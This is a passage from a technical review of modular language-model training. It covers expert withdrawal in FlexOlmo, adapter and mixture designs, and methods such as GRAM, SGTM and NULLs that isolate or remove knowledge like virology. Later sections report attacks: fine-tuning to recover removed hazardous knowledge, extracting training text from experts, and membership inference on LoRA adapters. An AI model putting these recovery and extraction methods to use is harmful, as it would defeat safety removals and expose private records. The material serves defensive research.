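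Suppose a news publisher contributes an expert and later withdraws. The developer deletes the expert, its bias and its router vector, but the publisher's data has already influenced the other experts' router vectors. The publisher's classifier chose some of the documents used to train them, and its expert took part in the tuning, so the other vectors adjusted to it. If the news expert handled reports about share prices well, tuning may have lowered the mathematics expert's score on such reports. That lower score would remain after the news expert was deleted, so the model would route some of these reports differently from one that had never included the publisher.

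The remaining influence is probably slight. The router vectors hold about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters, and the tuning text is all public, so the vectors are very unlikely to reproduce a private article. But withdrawing an expert from the tuned version removes its influence only approximately, and nobody has measured how much remains.

A developer can restore the exact guarantee by repeating the tuning from the untuned vectors, without the withdrawn expert or the documents its classifier selected. This takes 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what each expert trained on. That is reasonable for an occasional withdrawal, but access control would take much more compute because every access policy would need its own tuned router. Skipping the tuning is simpler but lowers the average score by 1.1 points. Mathematics improves from 48.5 to 52.1, while question answering falls from 59.8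 to 53.2.

Neither version lets an owner recall weights that others have already downloaded. Ai2, the research institute behind FlexOlmo, promises in *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) that owners can deactivate their data at any time. A developer can keep that promise for a model it runs on its own servers. But Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights, and removing an expert from the next release would not affect existing copies. An owner who may want to withdraw should contribute only to a model whose weights stay under the developer's control.

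Shi reports that the Cancer AI Alliance is using FlexOlmo to train a model on clinical records from several cancer centres without any patient data leaving the centre that collected it. The dissertation gives no results from this project.

### Smaller experts and the Danish project

Each FlexOlmo expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, regardless of how much there is to learn from its owner's data. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller experts would be enough. They compressed the six experts that Ai2 had made public instead of training new ones. The expert for educational text was not public, so it was not included.

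For each weight matrix, Pirchert and colleagues subtracted the public expert's weights from the contributed expert's weights to get the change made by the owner's training. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by size, and kept only the r largest patterns. They could store the result as two thin matrices, like a LoRA adapter of rank r. The model adds this result to the public expert's weights when the router selects the contributed expert.

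Pirchert and colleagues chose each expert's rank by the expert's score on nine multiple-choice tests. The best rank was 2,048 for mathematics, 64 for code and 1 for news. This made the mathematics expert 31% smaller and the news expert 99.96% smaller. Tests of factual knowledge generally needed low ranks, and tests of reasoning needed high ones.

With four experts active, the compressed mixture averaged 47.18 on 120 tasks, compared with 45.46 for the full-size experts. It had 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion. The ranks were chosen using multiple-choice tests, but the average also rose on the other five groups of tasks, from 41.1 to 42.7.

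Discarding most of the specialist training probably improved the model because the full-size experts had damaged some of the public model's general abilities, and compression brought them closer to that model again. A mixture of the public expert and a news expert of rank 64 averaged 46.31, higher than the full-size mixture of seven. Activating all seven full-size experts for every token lowered the average further, to 41.30.

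The choice of tests also favours compression. All six groups of tasks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and none requires the model to write news, poetry or code. A news expert of rank 1 can hold very little of what it learned from its owner's articles, and these tests would not reveal the loss. An owner who wants to keep specialist knowledge would need to choose the rank using tests on that subject. For the mathematics expert, even the largest useful rank lowered the average by 1.3%.

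Compression itself keeps the experts isolated, because each small expert depends only on the public expert, one contributed expert and a rank chosen from that contributed expert's results. Pirchert and colleagues did not tune the router after compression. If the router vectors they started from were also untuned, removing a small expert is as exact as removing a full-size one.

FlexMoRE came out of Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish. In Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project's researchers say they want hospitals, universities, public bodies and smaller companies to contribute what they know without sharing their records. The eventual system would let users download only the experts they need, such as those for a few languages and subjects, and run them together on their own hardware.

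So far, the project has built the architecture and tested it with Ai2's existing experts. It also publishes Danish training data and conventional Danish language models. Ai2's account does not mention any expert that a Danish hospital or public body has trained on its own records, so pooling national expertise is still a plan. The plan also makes withdrawal harder to enforce, because an institution could not remove its expert from users' computers once they have downloaded it.

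### Modular post-training

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training stages, called post-training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the modular approach to these stages. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a 7-billion-parameter assistant and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. BAR's main purpose is to let developers update one ability without retraining the others.

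The mathematics and code experts train first on large amounts of text on their subject, then on example answers, and finally on problems that a program can check, using a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces correct answers. The tool-use and safety experts train only on example answers.

Morrison and colleagues found that they could not keep the shared weights frozen throughout, as FlexOlmo does. Tool use relies on special new tokens, and the model can't learn them if the layers that read and write tokens never change. With those layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject, against 46.4 with them unfrozen. With the attention layers frozen, the mathematics expert made no progress in reinforcement learning. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared weights at each stage:

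| Stage | Shared weights that change |
|---|---|
| Reading text on the subject | None |
| Learning from example answers | The layers that read and write tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | All, including attention |

After training, each expert has its own version of the shared weights. BAR averages these versions, places the experts alongside the original model's feed-forward layers, and trains a router on 5% of the example answers from all subjects.

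Across 19 benchmarks, the merged model averaged 49.1, compared with 31.3 for the original assistant. Repeating all the stages on all the data together gave 50.5, so training the abilities separately lowered the average by 1.4 points. Retraining without the first stage gave 47.8. Merging ordinary models by averaging all their weights gave only 6.5. These averages are not comparable with FlexOlmo's, which come from different tests.

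The method also makes the model easier to update. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a version trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the merged model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. None of its scores on the other subjects fell by more than half a point.

But deleting a BAR expert does not fully remove its data. Let W₀ be an attention weight in the original model, and let Δ_math and Δ_code be the changes made to it by the mathematics and code experts' training. The tool-use and safety experts leave attention unchanged, so averaging over all four gives

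W = W₀ + ¼ · (Δ_math + Δ_code).

If a developer deletes only the mathematics expert's feed-forward layers, a quarter of Δ_math remains in the attention weights that every user shares. The layers that read and write tokens similarly retain part of the changes from all four experts. The router has also learned from examples of every subject. BAR therefore meets neither the condition for parameter isolation nor the one for secure routing. Morrison and colleagues do not present BAR as a method of access control.

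A developer who has kept each expert's version of the shared weights can still remove the data exactly without retraining the other experts. The developer averages the remaining versions, which changes the formula above to W₀ + ⅓ · Δ_code, and trains a new router without the mathematics examples. Results for models merged from fewer experts indicate how this would affect performance. Without the safety expert, the merged model scored 74.9 on safety instead of 94.0, while its scores on the other subjects differed by less than two points.

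For access control, the developer would have to prepare a separate average and router for every access policy in use. Training the router is also a problem for owners who can't share their data, because it requires example answers from every subject. Similar public documents, picked with FlexOlmo's method, could replace those examples, but the closed data would again have some influence on the router through the classifiers that pick the documents.

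## Experiments that isolate knowledge within a single training run

Separate training works better for a few large domains than for many small ones, because a module that starts from scratch on a small domain has to learn ordinary language from that domain alone. DEMix trains a separate expert for each domain in this way. Roland and colleagues tested it on children's stories, using four topics as the small domains. With a topic's expert switched on, DEMix predicted that topic's stories only as well as an ordinary model did after 18% of its training.

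FlexOlmo and the adapter systems avoid this problem because every module starts from a trained public model, but their modules still can't learn from each other. If two hospitals each hold a few hundred records of a rare disease, neither hospital's expert learns from the other's records. The number of modules is also limited, since nobody could store a full-size expert for each of the six million articles in the English Wikipedia.

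Other researchers therefore train one model on all the data in a single run and control which weights each text can change. Most weights learn from all the data, while small removable parts learn what is specific to one domain. In the versions tested so far, each domain also has some influence on the shared weights, so none satisfies non-interference. Developers have to measure how much of a domain's knowledge remains in the model after they switch off the part for that domain.

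### Data filtering as the standard

These measurements use data filtering as the baseline. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed that text from the training data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering cut the model's lead over random guessing by 33% without reducing its useful abilities.

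Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering did less damage to other abilities than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical knowledge. Filtering also worked better on larger models, and on the largest it slowed progress on medical text by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute.

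Filtering has two drawbacks for access control. It produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so five different sets of abilities require five training runs. It also depends on finding the text to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data, and the model would still learn from the 2% of hazardous documents that the classifier missed.

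### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed a way to steer what each part of a network learns. During training, each weight has a gradient, which indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the training text. Multiplying by 1 leaves learning unchanged, and multiplying by 0 stops it.

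Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the outputs of chosen neurons, which are the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. They replace a neuron's output h with

m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h),

where m is the mask and stop(h) has the same value as h, but the program treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The result always equals h, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose h = w · x, with w = 0.5 and x = 2, and the gradient of the loss with respect to h is 3. The gradient for w is then 6, and a step of size 0.01 lowers w to 0.44. With m = 0, the model still uses h = 1 in its prediction, but w stays at 0.5.

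Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a model by adding neurons to some layers, using masks to direct learning about the subject to those neurons, and deleting them after training. They then train the model for a few more steps on other text to repair the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data.

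When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted later retraining best. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result for missing labels to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons first learn about forests from labelled forest stories. They are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so they already predict much of it correctly. The other weights then have less error to correct and learn less about forests. DEMix lacks this effect because only one expert per layer is active at a time. Its general expert learned directly from the unlabelled forest stories, and deleting the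 forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories.

Absorption can also take in more than the developer intended. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in the internal vectors of a model with 303 million parameters. The words most closely aligned with that position afterwards included Oregon, Colorado and Texas. This breadth helps a developer who wants to use a few examples to remove a broad subject, but it is a drawback if related knowledge has to stay.

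A larger test routed 20 tokens related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.182 higher on virology text and 0.032 higher on web text, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity. The removal was therefore selective but fairly weak.

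### Masking the weights themselves

Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at a neuron also disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers, and it leaves some later weights free to learn from the restricted text. Their method, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It reserves a few neurons and one attention head, which is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, for the subject to be removed. Training follows three rules, given here for biology:

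| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle rule trains the model to work without its biology weights, so deleting them later does less damage. The last rule allows absorption.

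To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of those two token counts, about 0.7%. For filtering, it is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish token that the filter misses. At the largest size, 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

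They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter, and its loss on the three related subjects lay between theirs. So it kept more knowledge of those subjects than the strict filter while learning less biology from them than the weak one. On general text, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

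The knowledge was also slow to return. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a method that alters a finished model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

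SGTM may resist relearning partly because it is a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that were equally good at general text, it relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one in the later stages.

### Core and auxiliary modules in GRAM

SGTM removes one subject, but access control needs several that a developer can switch on separately. Roland and colleagues adapted gradient routing for this in GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method they built to restrict virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Every feed-forward layer has one large core module, which is always on, and a small auxiliary module for each restricted domain. Their outputs simply add up:

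output = core(x) + m₁ · aux₁(x) + … + m₄ · aux₄(x),

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. Labels on the training data determine which modules are active during training, and the user's permissions determine it afterwards.

The shared weights include the core modules, the attention layers and the layers that read and write tokens. Two probabilities control which weights a batch changes:

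- **On virology text**, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result. The shared weights learn from it with probability p, which was 0.3 in the story experiments and 0.5 in the main experiment on dual-use text.
- **On core text**, the shared weights always learn. With probability q, one randomly chosen auxiliary module is also active and learns too. This probability was 0.5 for stories and 0.2 for dual-use text, and its purpose is to keep general performance steady whichever modules are on.

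Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model reads virology text. In the main dual-use experiment, however, half of the virology batches changed the general weights, which every user shares. This breaks the parameter isolation condition, so GRAM does not guarantee non-interference.

To restore the guarantee, GRAM would need both p and q to be zero, and a schedule of core batches that doesn't depend on the restricted data. Setting only p to zero would not be enough, because the virology module is active on some core batches while the shared weights are being trained. The module's output depends on the virology papers it was trained on, and that output affects the error that the shared weights are trained to reduce. SGTM has the same indirect path through unlabelled text.

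Roland and colleagues varied each probability separately on the story data, but they did not set both to zero together. To interpret the results, one needs their measure, the compute ratio. They record how an ordinary model's loss on a domain falls during training and fit a curve,

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Inverting the curve converts any loss ℓ into a number of steps,

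s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio is this number divided by the corresponding number for the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts the domain as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

Small differences in loss can produce large differences in this ratio. Suppose A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. The ordinary model's loss is 3.98 after 10,000 steps and 4.27, only 7% higher, after about 5,000. A model that finishes with a loss of 4.27 therefore has a ratio of 0.5. So a ratio of 0.5 on virology does not mean that the model knows half as much virology as the ordinary model.

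With q at 0.5, raising p from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics. Letting restricted text change the shared weights therefore improves the model but weakens the removal. With q at 0 and p at 0.3, the ratio on core stories was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on.

### Results on stories and dual-use text

Roland and colleagues ran the story experiment on two million short stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core. The models had 26 million parameters. Data filtering required training five models, one on the core stories alone and four on the core plus one topic each.

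They compared GRAM with DEMix, MaxEnt and two methods that fine-tune a model first trained on core stories. One trains a LoRA adapter for each topic, and the other fine-tunes a full copy of the model. MaxEnt takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to make uncertain predictions about the unwanted topics. The table gives average compute ratios, and its last column shows the ratio for removed topics after 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 text samples from each topic.

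| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because stories about aliens share most of their language with other stories. The target for removal is therefore the filtered models' score rather than zero, and GRAM's score differs from it by less than the measurement uncertainty. The LoRA adapters scored lower partly because the model was weaker, since they also did worse on core stories. MaxEnt appeared to remove some knowledge, but fine-tuning restored almost all of it.

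In one sample, GRAM continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside. It wrote about a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

The dual-use experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Each restricted domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM and the LoRA adapters roughly matched data filtering on core, retained and removed domains. Each method used as much computation as one ordinary training run, while filtering required five runs.

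To test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed domain, for up to 200 passes. GRAM, the LoRA adapters and filtering all resisted recovery well, but fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt's removal.

The LoRA version matters for the code assistant because it isolates parameters exactly if the labels are right. Its frozen base model trains only on core text, and each adapter trains on one restricted domain mixed with core text. A company that needs only one restricted domain at a time can therefore keep non-interference, with very little loss of performance in this experiment. Roland and colleagues caution that the small amount of restricted data favours LoRA.

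GRAM worked better than LoRA adapters when several domains were on at once. With all four modules active, GRAM predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, so one training run gives 16 usable combinations. Combining all four LoRA adapters made predictions worse in every domain. GRAM's advantage is surprising because training never activated more than one auxiliary module at a time, and Roland and colleagues do not know the cause. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, replacing GRAM's modules with LoRA adapters made little difference to how well it retained and removed domains, so the training method is a more likely explanation than the shape of the modules.

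GRAM also handled more domains in the story data. When the number of auxiliary topics rose from 4 to 20, with the same total amount of text for them, the ratio stayed at about 0.9 for retained topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 for removed topics.

### Larger models and harder recovery

Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. For GRAM, the LoRA adapters and filtering alike, the compute ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew, while performance on core text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

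The likely reason is that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its later progress on virology comes from virology papers, and a model without those papers falls further behind. But Roland and colleagues caution in their blog post that the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. The larger models were still better in absolute terms at the domains they were supposed to lack, so a developer who wants to keep a model's virology knowledge below a fixed level of danger cannot rely on the falling ratio.

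The apparent gain in resistance to fine-tuning also needs care, because the attacker in these tests always had about half a million tokens per domain. That was about 22% of the domain's training text at 50 million parameters but only 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues expect the scores to improve with size for this reason. Anthropic's summary describes attempts to bypass the protection as relatively harder and more expensive at larger sizes, but the tests do not show how well a large model would withstand an attacker whose data grew along with it.

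The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on retained virology, probably because of a change in how the training program handled large batches. These batches do not fit in a GPU's memory, so the program adds up the gradients from several smaller batches before it changes the weights. The way it did this for the smaller GRAM models appears to have diluted what the auxiliary modules learned. Roland and colleagues compensated by showing those models the restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they corrected the method but kept the extra text. In a single 200-million-parameter run without the extra text, the correction raised the retained ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed ratio almost unchanged. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, so the exact values at those sizes are uncertain.

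### Missing labels

Most of these experiments assume that every text has the right label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after hiding the labels of half the data. Filtering and the LoRA adapters treated the unlabelled half as core text. GRAM kept all its modules active on that half and updated every weight.

With all restricted domains switched off, the compute ratio for those domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRA adapters. GRAM scored slightly lower on core text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains GRAM's lower ratio on the restricted domains. The virology module was already good at virology from training on the labelled papers, so it absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones.

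Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this in their bilingual model. When they fed it unlabelled Spanish text without masks, the Spanish weights received much stronger updates than from English text. The shared weights received similarly strong updates from both languages, so update size does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

The test with half the labels hidden was favourable to GRAM because the labels were hidden at random, so the labelled and unlabelled virology papers were alike. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might miss every paper about a newly discovered virus because the papers use unfamiliar terms, leaving the virology module with no labelled examples of that subject. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

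Filtering may also work better with bad labels than this comparison suggests. Rathi and Radford report that it can withstand noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for training. Their 7,000-fold slowdown also indicates far stronger removal than in any of Roland and colleagues' experiments. The domains and methods differ, but one plausible reason is that Rathi and Radford removed medical content wherever it occurred, while GRAM's core data still included ordinary web pages that touch on biology.

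For the code assistant, each file's label comes from its repository, so few labels are missing. Absorption could still reduce the harm from a file that someone copied from closed repository B into open repository A. B's module might learn part of the copy's content, even though the file has A's label. That would lower the risk of a leak, but the company would have to run tests to find out by how much.

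### Six million removable sources

GRAM needs one module per domain, which becomes impractical if any single document might need to be removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead gives each source a small selection of neurons from a common pool. In the largest experiment with these models, called NULLs, every feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each Wikipedia article activated 100 neurons from the pool. A pseudo-random number generator chose them using the article's title as its starting value, so the program could recreate the selection without storing it.

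The selections overlap. If article A uses 100 of the 8,000 neurons, each of article B's 100 neurons has a 1 in 80 chance of being among them. The two articles therefore share 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 neurons on average. The probability that they share none is

(7,900/8,000) × (7,899/7,999) × … × (7,801/7,901) ≈ 0.28,

so about 72% of pairs share at least one. With six million articles, each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 of them.

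Information specific to an article still tends to collect in the neurons selected for that article. Suppose only one article gives the name of a village's first mayor. The shared neurons learn from that article, but every other article also changes them and can overwrite what they learned. Each neuron selected for the article is active for only 1 in 80 other articles, so it keeps the name more easily. Once the selected neurons predict the name correctly, little error remains for the shared neurons to correct, and any trace of the name in them tends to fade. The shared neurons do retain facts that many articles repeat, because the repetition keeps reinforcing those facts.

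To unlearn an article, the developer stops using the neurons selected for it and instead activates those selected for the most similar remaining article. This takes no further training, but the article's information stays in the weights, so the method only works if the developer controls the server. Ghosal and colleagues also describe removing an article permanently by setting the weights of its 100 neurons to zero. They do not test this, and it would soon damage the model because each removal deletes an average of 1/80 of the remaining pool. About half the pool would be gone after 55 articles, since (79/80)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.50.

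NULLs do not satisfy non-interference, because training on each article changes the shared neurons, the attention layers and some neurons that other articles also use. The evidence for isolation comes from comparing the model with one retrained without the articles in question.

### Facts that survive removal

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia for seven passes, about 32 billion tokens. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with one correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. To test whether the model knew a fact, they used a truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of the wrong ones, after adjusting for length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

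The facts fall into three groups. Shared facts appear in several articles. Unique facts appear in only one article, and a model retrained without that article gets them wrong. Inferred facts also appear in only one article, but the retrained model still gets them right because other articles imply them. For example, a model trained without the article about a French village may still infer the village's region from articles about neighbouring villages.

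When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's selection, the model lost the facts unique to that article and kept the inferred and shared ones, as the retrained model did. Two methods that alter a finished model did much worse, damaging knowledge from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target knowledge.

No method of removing a source can remove facts that the model infers from other sources, since even retraining leaves them in place. This is acceptable if the aim is to remove one article's influence. But someone who wants a private fact removed may be disappointed, because the model might still guess it without the only page that states it.

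Ghosal and colleagues tested attacks on a different model, trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They divided the web text into 5,000 clusters by subject and treated the books as one more cluster. When the books' neurons were switched off, the model predicted the books no better than a model trained on the web text alone. When prompted with the opening sentence of the series, it wrote about a city council meeting.

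The researchers also used a program to search for short prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. This worked about as well on the model with the neurons off as on one that had never seen the books. The two models also learned the books at a similar rate when fine-tuned on part of the text. By contrast, fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the removal by NPO, a method that alters a finished model.

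This isolation did not measurably lower scores on four standard tests, where the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model 55.5%. Leakage grew slightly when sources shared more neurons, and it would probably also grow if the source labels were unreliable. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the underlying design, isolation weakened when half of the repeated texts appeared under inconsistent identifiers.

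The design only partly fits the code assistant. For each prompt, the system picks the one source whose text is most similar, so it would have to exclude closed repositories before making that comparison. An engineer with access to five repositories would get the specific knowledge of only one at a time. Developers also have to choose the sources before training, so a model that treats each publisher as a source can't later remove a single article.

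### Modules that form without labels

Without using subject labels, *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a mixture of experts in which related experts come to work as a group. With an ordinary router, one document may use nearly all the experts. EMO first uses the router's average scores to select a pool of experts for the whole document, and the router then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. The method needs to know only where each document begins and ends.

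The size of the pool varies at random between documents so that the finished model works with groups of experts of any size. Wang and colleagues also had to change how they applied the rule that spreads work evenly over the experts. Applying it to only a few documents at a time pushed each document's tokens toward different experts and made training unstable. Applying it across many documents solved the problem.

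The model has 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. It performed about as well as an ordinary mixture of experts. With only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, its score on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, while the ordinary model's fell by about 10. With one-eighth of the experts, the drops were about 3 and 15 points. Its experts also grouped tokens by subject, such as health or US politics, whereas those in the ordinary model responded to features such as prepositions and proper names.

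Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off experts for gambling or risky biomedical knowledge, but they have not tested this. Their results show that a few experts are enough to perform well on a subject, not that the remaining experts contain no knowledge of it. All documents train the attention layers and one expert that is always active, and nothing prevents a biomedical paper from also training experts outside the biomedical group. Since no labels determine which data trains which expert, EMO is useful for saving memory but offers no basis yet for an access policy.

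### Entangled abilities and untested conditions

General biology overlaps with virology, so a developer who routes only virology papers to the module leaves some virology ability in the core. Routing general biology there too would remove useful knowledge whenever the module is off. Anthropic considers this overlap a deeper open problem for both data filtering and GRAM.

The models are also small by current standards. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to test for dangerous abilities. Like Roland and colleagues, they rely mainly on loss, which may not reflect whether a user could complete a harmful task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its Claude models and is unsure whether it will.

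Nobody has tested whether the separation in GRAM or NULLs survives post-training. BAR gives some reason for concern, because its mathematics expert made no progress in reinforcement learning until the researchers unfroze the shared attention layers. If a GRAM model also needed its shared layers unfrozen while its virology module was switched on, virology knowledge could spread into the weights that every user shares.

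Users can also supply missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without dangerous knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt, as filtered models can. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can work out missing knowledge or keep learning after release. The reply was that a user would have to supply a large amount of virology text, which takes computation and gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer has that chance only while the model runs on its own servers.

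## Attack studies of shared modules

Separation protects a module's data only from people who cannot use that module. This rarely matters for the code assistant, because an engineer who is allowed to use A's adapter is also allowed to read repository A. It matters more for a hospital that contributes an expert to a shared model. The hospital wants doctors elsewhere to benefit from the expert, but neither they nor the developer who holds the weights are allowed to read its patient records. The hospital therefore needs to know how much of its data someone could recover from the expert. The developer, meanwhile, worries that a contributed expert could damage the model.

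### Extracting text from a FlexOlmo expert

Shi and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could extract from FlexOlmo's mathematics data. They took 10,000 documents from the training set, gave the model a 32-token opening from each, and had it write 256 more tokens. They repeated this ten times per document with different random choices. A document counted as extracted if any of the ten continuations was at least 90% similar to the original. They measured similarity by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a 1,000-character passage could contain about 100 errors and still count.

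| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics expert alone | 1.6% |
| Merged FlexOlmo, including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Deliberately overfitted model, trained for 100 passes over a small dataset | 60% |

The overfitted model was a check that the test can detect memorization. The public model's 0.1% is a baseline, since some openings have only one likely continuation, which a model can produce without having seen the document. The expert on its own reproduced about 160 documents and the public model 10, so the expert had clearly memorized some of its training data.

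The merged model reproduced about 70, probably because the other experts also influence each token. That figure applies to users who can only send prompts to the merged model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the mathematics expert with less interference from the others, so 1.6% is a better estimate for them. This is still approximate, because Shi and colleagues measured it on an ordinary model trained on the mathematics data, not on the expert inside FlexOlmo.

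Shi and colleagues chose mathematics because it was their smallest dataset and the expert trained on it three times, so they expect lower rates for their other datasets. A hospital can't assume lower rates for its own records, because it may have far less text and train on it more often. The overfitted model shows how high the rate can go in that case.

The test also misses some leaks. If a model gave a patient's name and diagnosis but worded the rest of the record differently, the record would not count as extracted. An attacker with the weights could also make far more than ten attempts per document. On the other hand, the test supplied the real openings of documents, which many attackers would not have. The test shows that copying most of a large dataset this way is difficult, but it does not show that any particular record is safe.

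### Membership inference on adapters

Membership inference aims to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be enough for an attacker, even without the record's text. For example, if a dataset contains only patients of one cancer centre, learning that someone's record was in it reveals that the person was treated there.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen such attacks on LoRA adapters. The attacker has the adapter's weights and the public base model, which anyone running the adapter needs. The base model makes the attack stronger because it shows how hard each text is to predict. Suppose a record has a loss of 2.0 with the adapter on. The adapter could have been trained on that record, or the text could just be easy to predict. If the loss is 3.0 with the adapter off, the adapter lowers it by 1.0. If the adapter lowers the loss on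 similar records by only 0.4, the larger drop suggests that this record was in the training data.

Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 texts, then tested how well attacks could distinguish 512 training texts from 512 others. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The best attack reached 0.765 on news, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. Attacks that didn't use the base model for comparison reached at most 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689. After ten passes, the AUC could approach 1.

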